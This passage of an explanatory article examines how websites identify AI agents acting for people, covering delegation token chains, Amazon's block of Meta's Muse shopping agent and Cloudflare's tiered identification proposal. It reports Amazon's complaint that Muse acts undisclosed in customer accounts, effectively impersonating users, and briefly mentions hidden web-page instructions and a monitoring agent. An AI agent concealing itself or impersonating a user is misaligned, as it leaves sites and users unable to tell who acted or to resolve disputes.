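| Where it works | Wherever the recipient trusts the issuer | One trust domain | Wherever the recipient trusts the first signer and can obtain the agents' keys |

In version 03 of the agent extension to Transaction Tokens, the scope can narrow each time a token is replaced. Prakash's criticism that the extension gives each service the same authority as its caller concerns an older draft.

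Inside Ana's company, I expect the central service's log and its ability to refuse a handover to matter more than saving a network call. Prakash's design is more useful for an agent that uses short-lived helpers at several organisations, since those organisations may not share a token service.

### Amazon blocks Meta's shopping agent

None of these designs helps when one organisation sends an agent to another with which it has no agreement. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop on websites, on 8 September 2026. Amazon blocked it late on Sunday 20 September. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to keep Muse off its site. Meta refused, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*.

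Amazon complains that Meta never sought permission, that its Muse agent doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse can open account pages and order histories when a customer asks it to. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* quotes Amazon describing an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, but Muse doesn't include any.

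Meta's account comes largely from its launch announcement. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta as saying that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them through secure storage. Meta also says that Muse runs in a secure virtual machine and asks the user before sensitive actions, and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

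Both accounts can be true, because they concern different risks. Keeping a password away from the model protects the password from hidden instructions on a web page, but Amazon still can't see who is acting. If Ana asks Muse to buy a kettle and Muse logs in with her password, Amazon's records show only Ana. This is impersonation in the technical sense. If Ana later disputes the order, Amazon can't tell whether she or Muse placed it.

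The text that Amazon requires would not settle such a dispute either, because any program can send it or leave it out, just as any MCP client can report a false name. A security practitioner writing in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to asking visitors for their names at an unmonitored door. The practitioner recommends a signed chain that links each agent to the person it acts for, but notes that no such protocol has been widely adopted between organisations.

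Even if Muse had identified itself, Amazon might still have blocked it. Amazon doesn't generally allow outside agents to shop in its store, as TechCentral.ie notes, and it has shopping agents of its own. A signed name would have made Muse easier to recognise and block, and an operator has little reason to identify its agent to a site that turns away every agent.

The law has not settled this. Amazon sued Perplexity AI over an earlier shopping agent, and SC Media reports that a court dismissed the case but did not bar Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms. According to Digital Trends, the ruling weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law but left room for contract claims. Amazon and Meta were still in talks when the block became public.

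### Four levels of identification

On 5 November, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, published a proposal called Trusted Agent Delegation with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes the proposal's example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who ordered it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If another uses her to guess passwords, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

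The proposal lets a website choose how much it needs to know about the person behind an agent:

| Tier | What the site receives | What it can do about abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Judge the agent as a whole |
| Session | An identifier for one running copy of the agent | Stop that session |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Block one customer, or build trust in one |
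| Unique | A third-party identifier that is the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Recognise the person across accounts and agents |

The agent itself would sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare's preferred method, so that a site can verify which agent and operator sent them. If a site reports an abusive user, the operator has to act, much as e-mail providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it lists an agent or operator as verified.

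The two companies are forming a working group and intend to take specific problems to the IETF, but the plan has no timetable. They have commercial interests in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells tools for managing agent traffic and World ID is one of the suggested credentials for the highest tier.

The shop in the Ezra example also needs to know that the client ordered the kettle. Even an identifier in the unique tier shows only which client Ezra was working for, so the shop needs evidence about the purchase itself, such as the client's signature on the exact order.

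### Accountability without a name

The case for identifying people is strongest where someone can lose money. Biometric Update cites a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention firm, in which 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud. Websites currently bear most of the cost. A site that can't single out an abusive user may block everyone who uses the same agent.

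How much privacy a person loses by being identified depends on what the site would have known anyway. When Muse logs in to Ana's Amazon account, Amazon already has her name, address and order history. Adding a signed statement that Muse is acting for her reveals little more about her and addresses part of Amazon's complaint. But if Ana asks an agent to compare prices at 20 shops or look up a medical condition, she is asking for something she could do in a browser without giving her name. If every site required the same permanent identifier, any two of the 20 shops could match their records about her.

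An operator can avoid this by giving each site a different identifier for Ana, as some identity providers already do. A shop would recognise her on her next visit and could block her, but shops couldn't use the identifiers to match their records of her. If she committed fraud, the shop would report the identifier and the operator would look up the person. Shops could still match their records by delivery address or card number, and the operator would know every site she had used.

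Under this arrangement, a site can hold a user accountable only if the operator cooperates. An operator that makes money from its users may be slow to act against them, and a blocked user can move to another operator and start again with a clean record. Those risks may justify requiring an identifier that follows the person everywhere to open a bank account, but they don't justify requiring one to read a price list. Sites that did so would encourage people to use agents that pose as ordinary browsers.

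Chains between companies raise a smaller version of the same problem. A token that names Ana, ledger-assistant and scan-reader shows the accounting vendor how her employer organises its work. Raut therefore requires that, before a token leaves the company, the token service remove internal identifiers the recipient doesn't need. The company has to keep the full record itself for at least as long as anyone might dispute a transaction. If it deletes its log after 30 days and a supplier questions a payment after 60, it can no longer trace the vendor's transaction identifier to a person.
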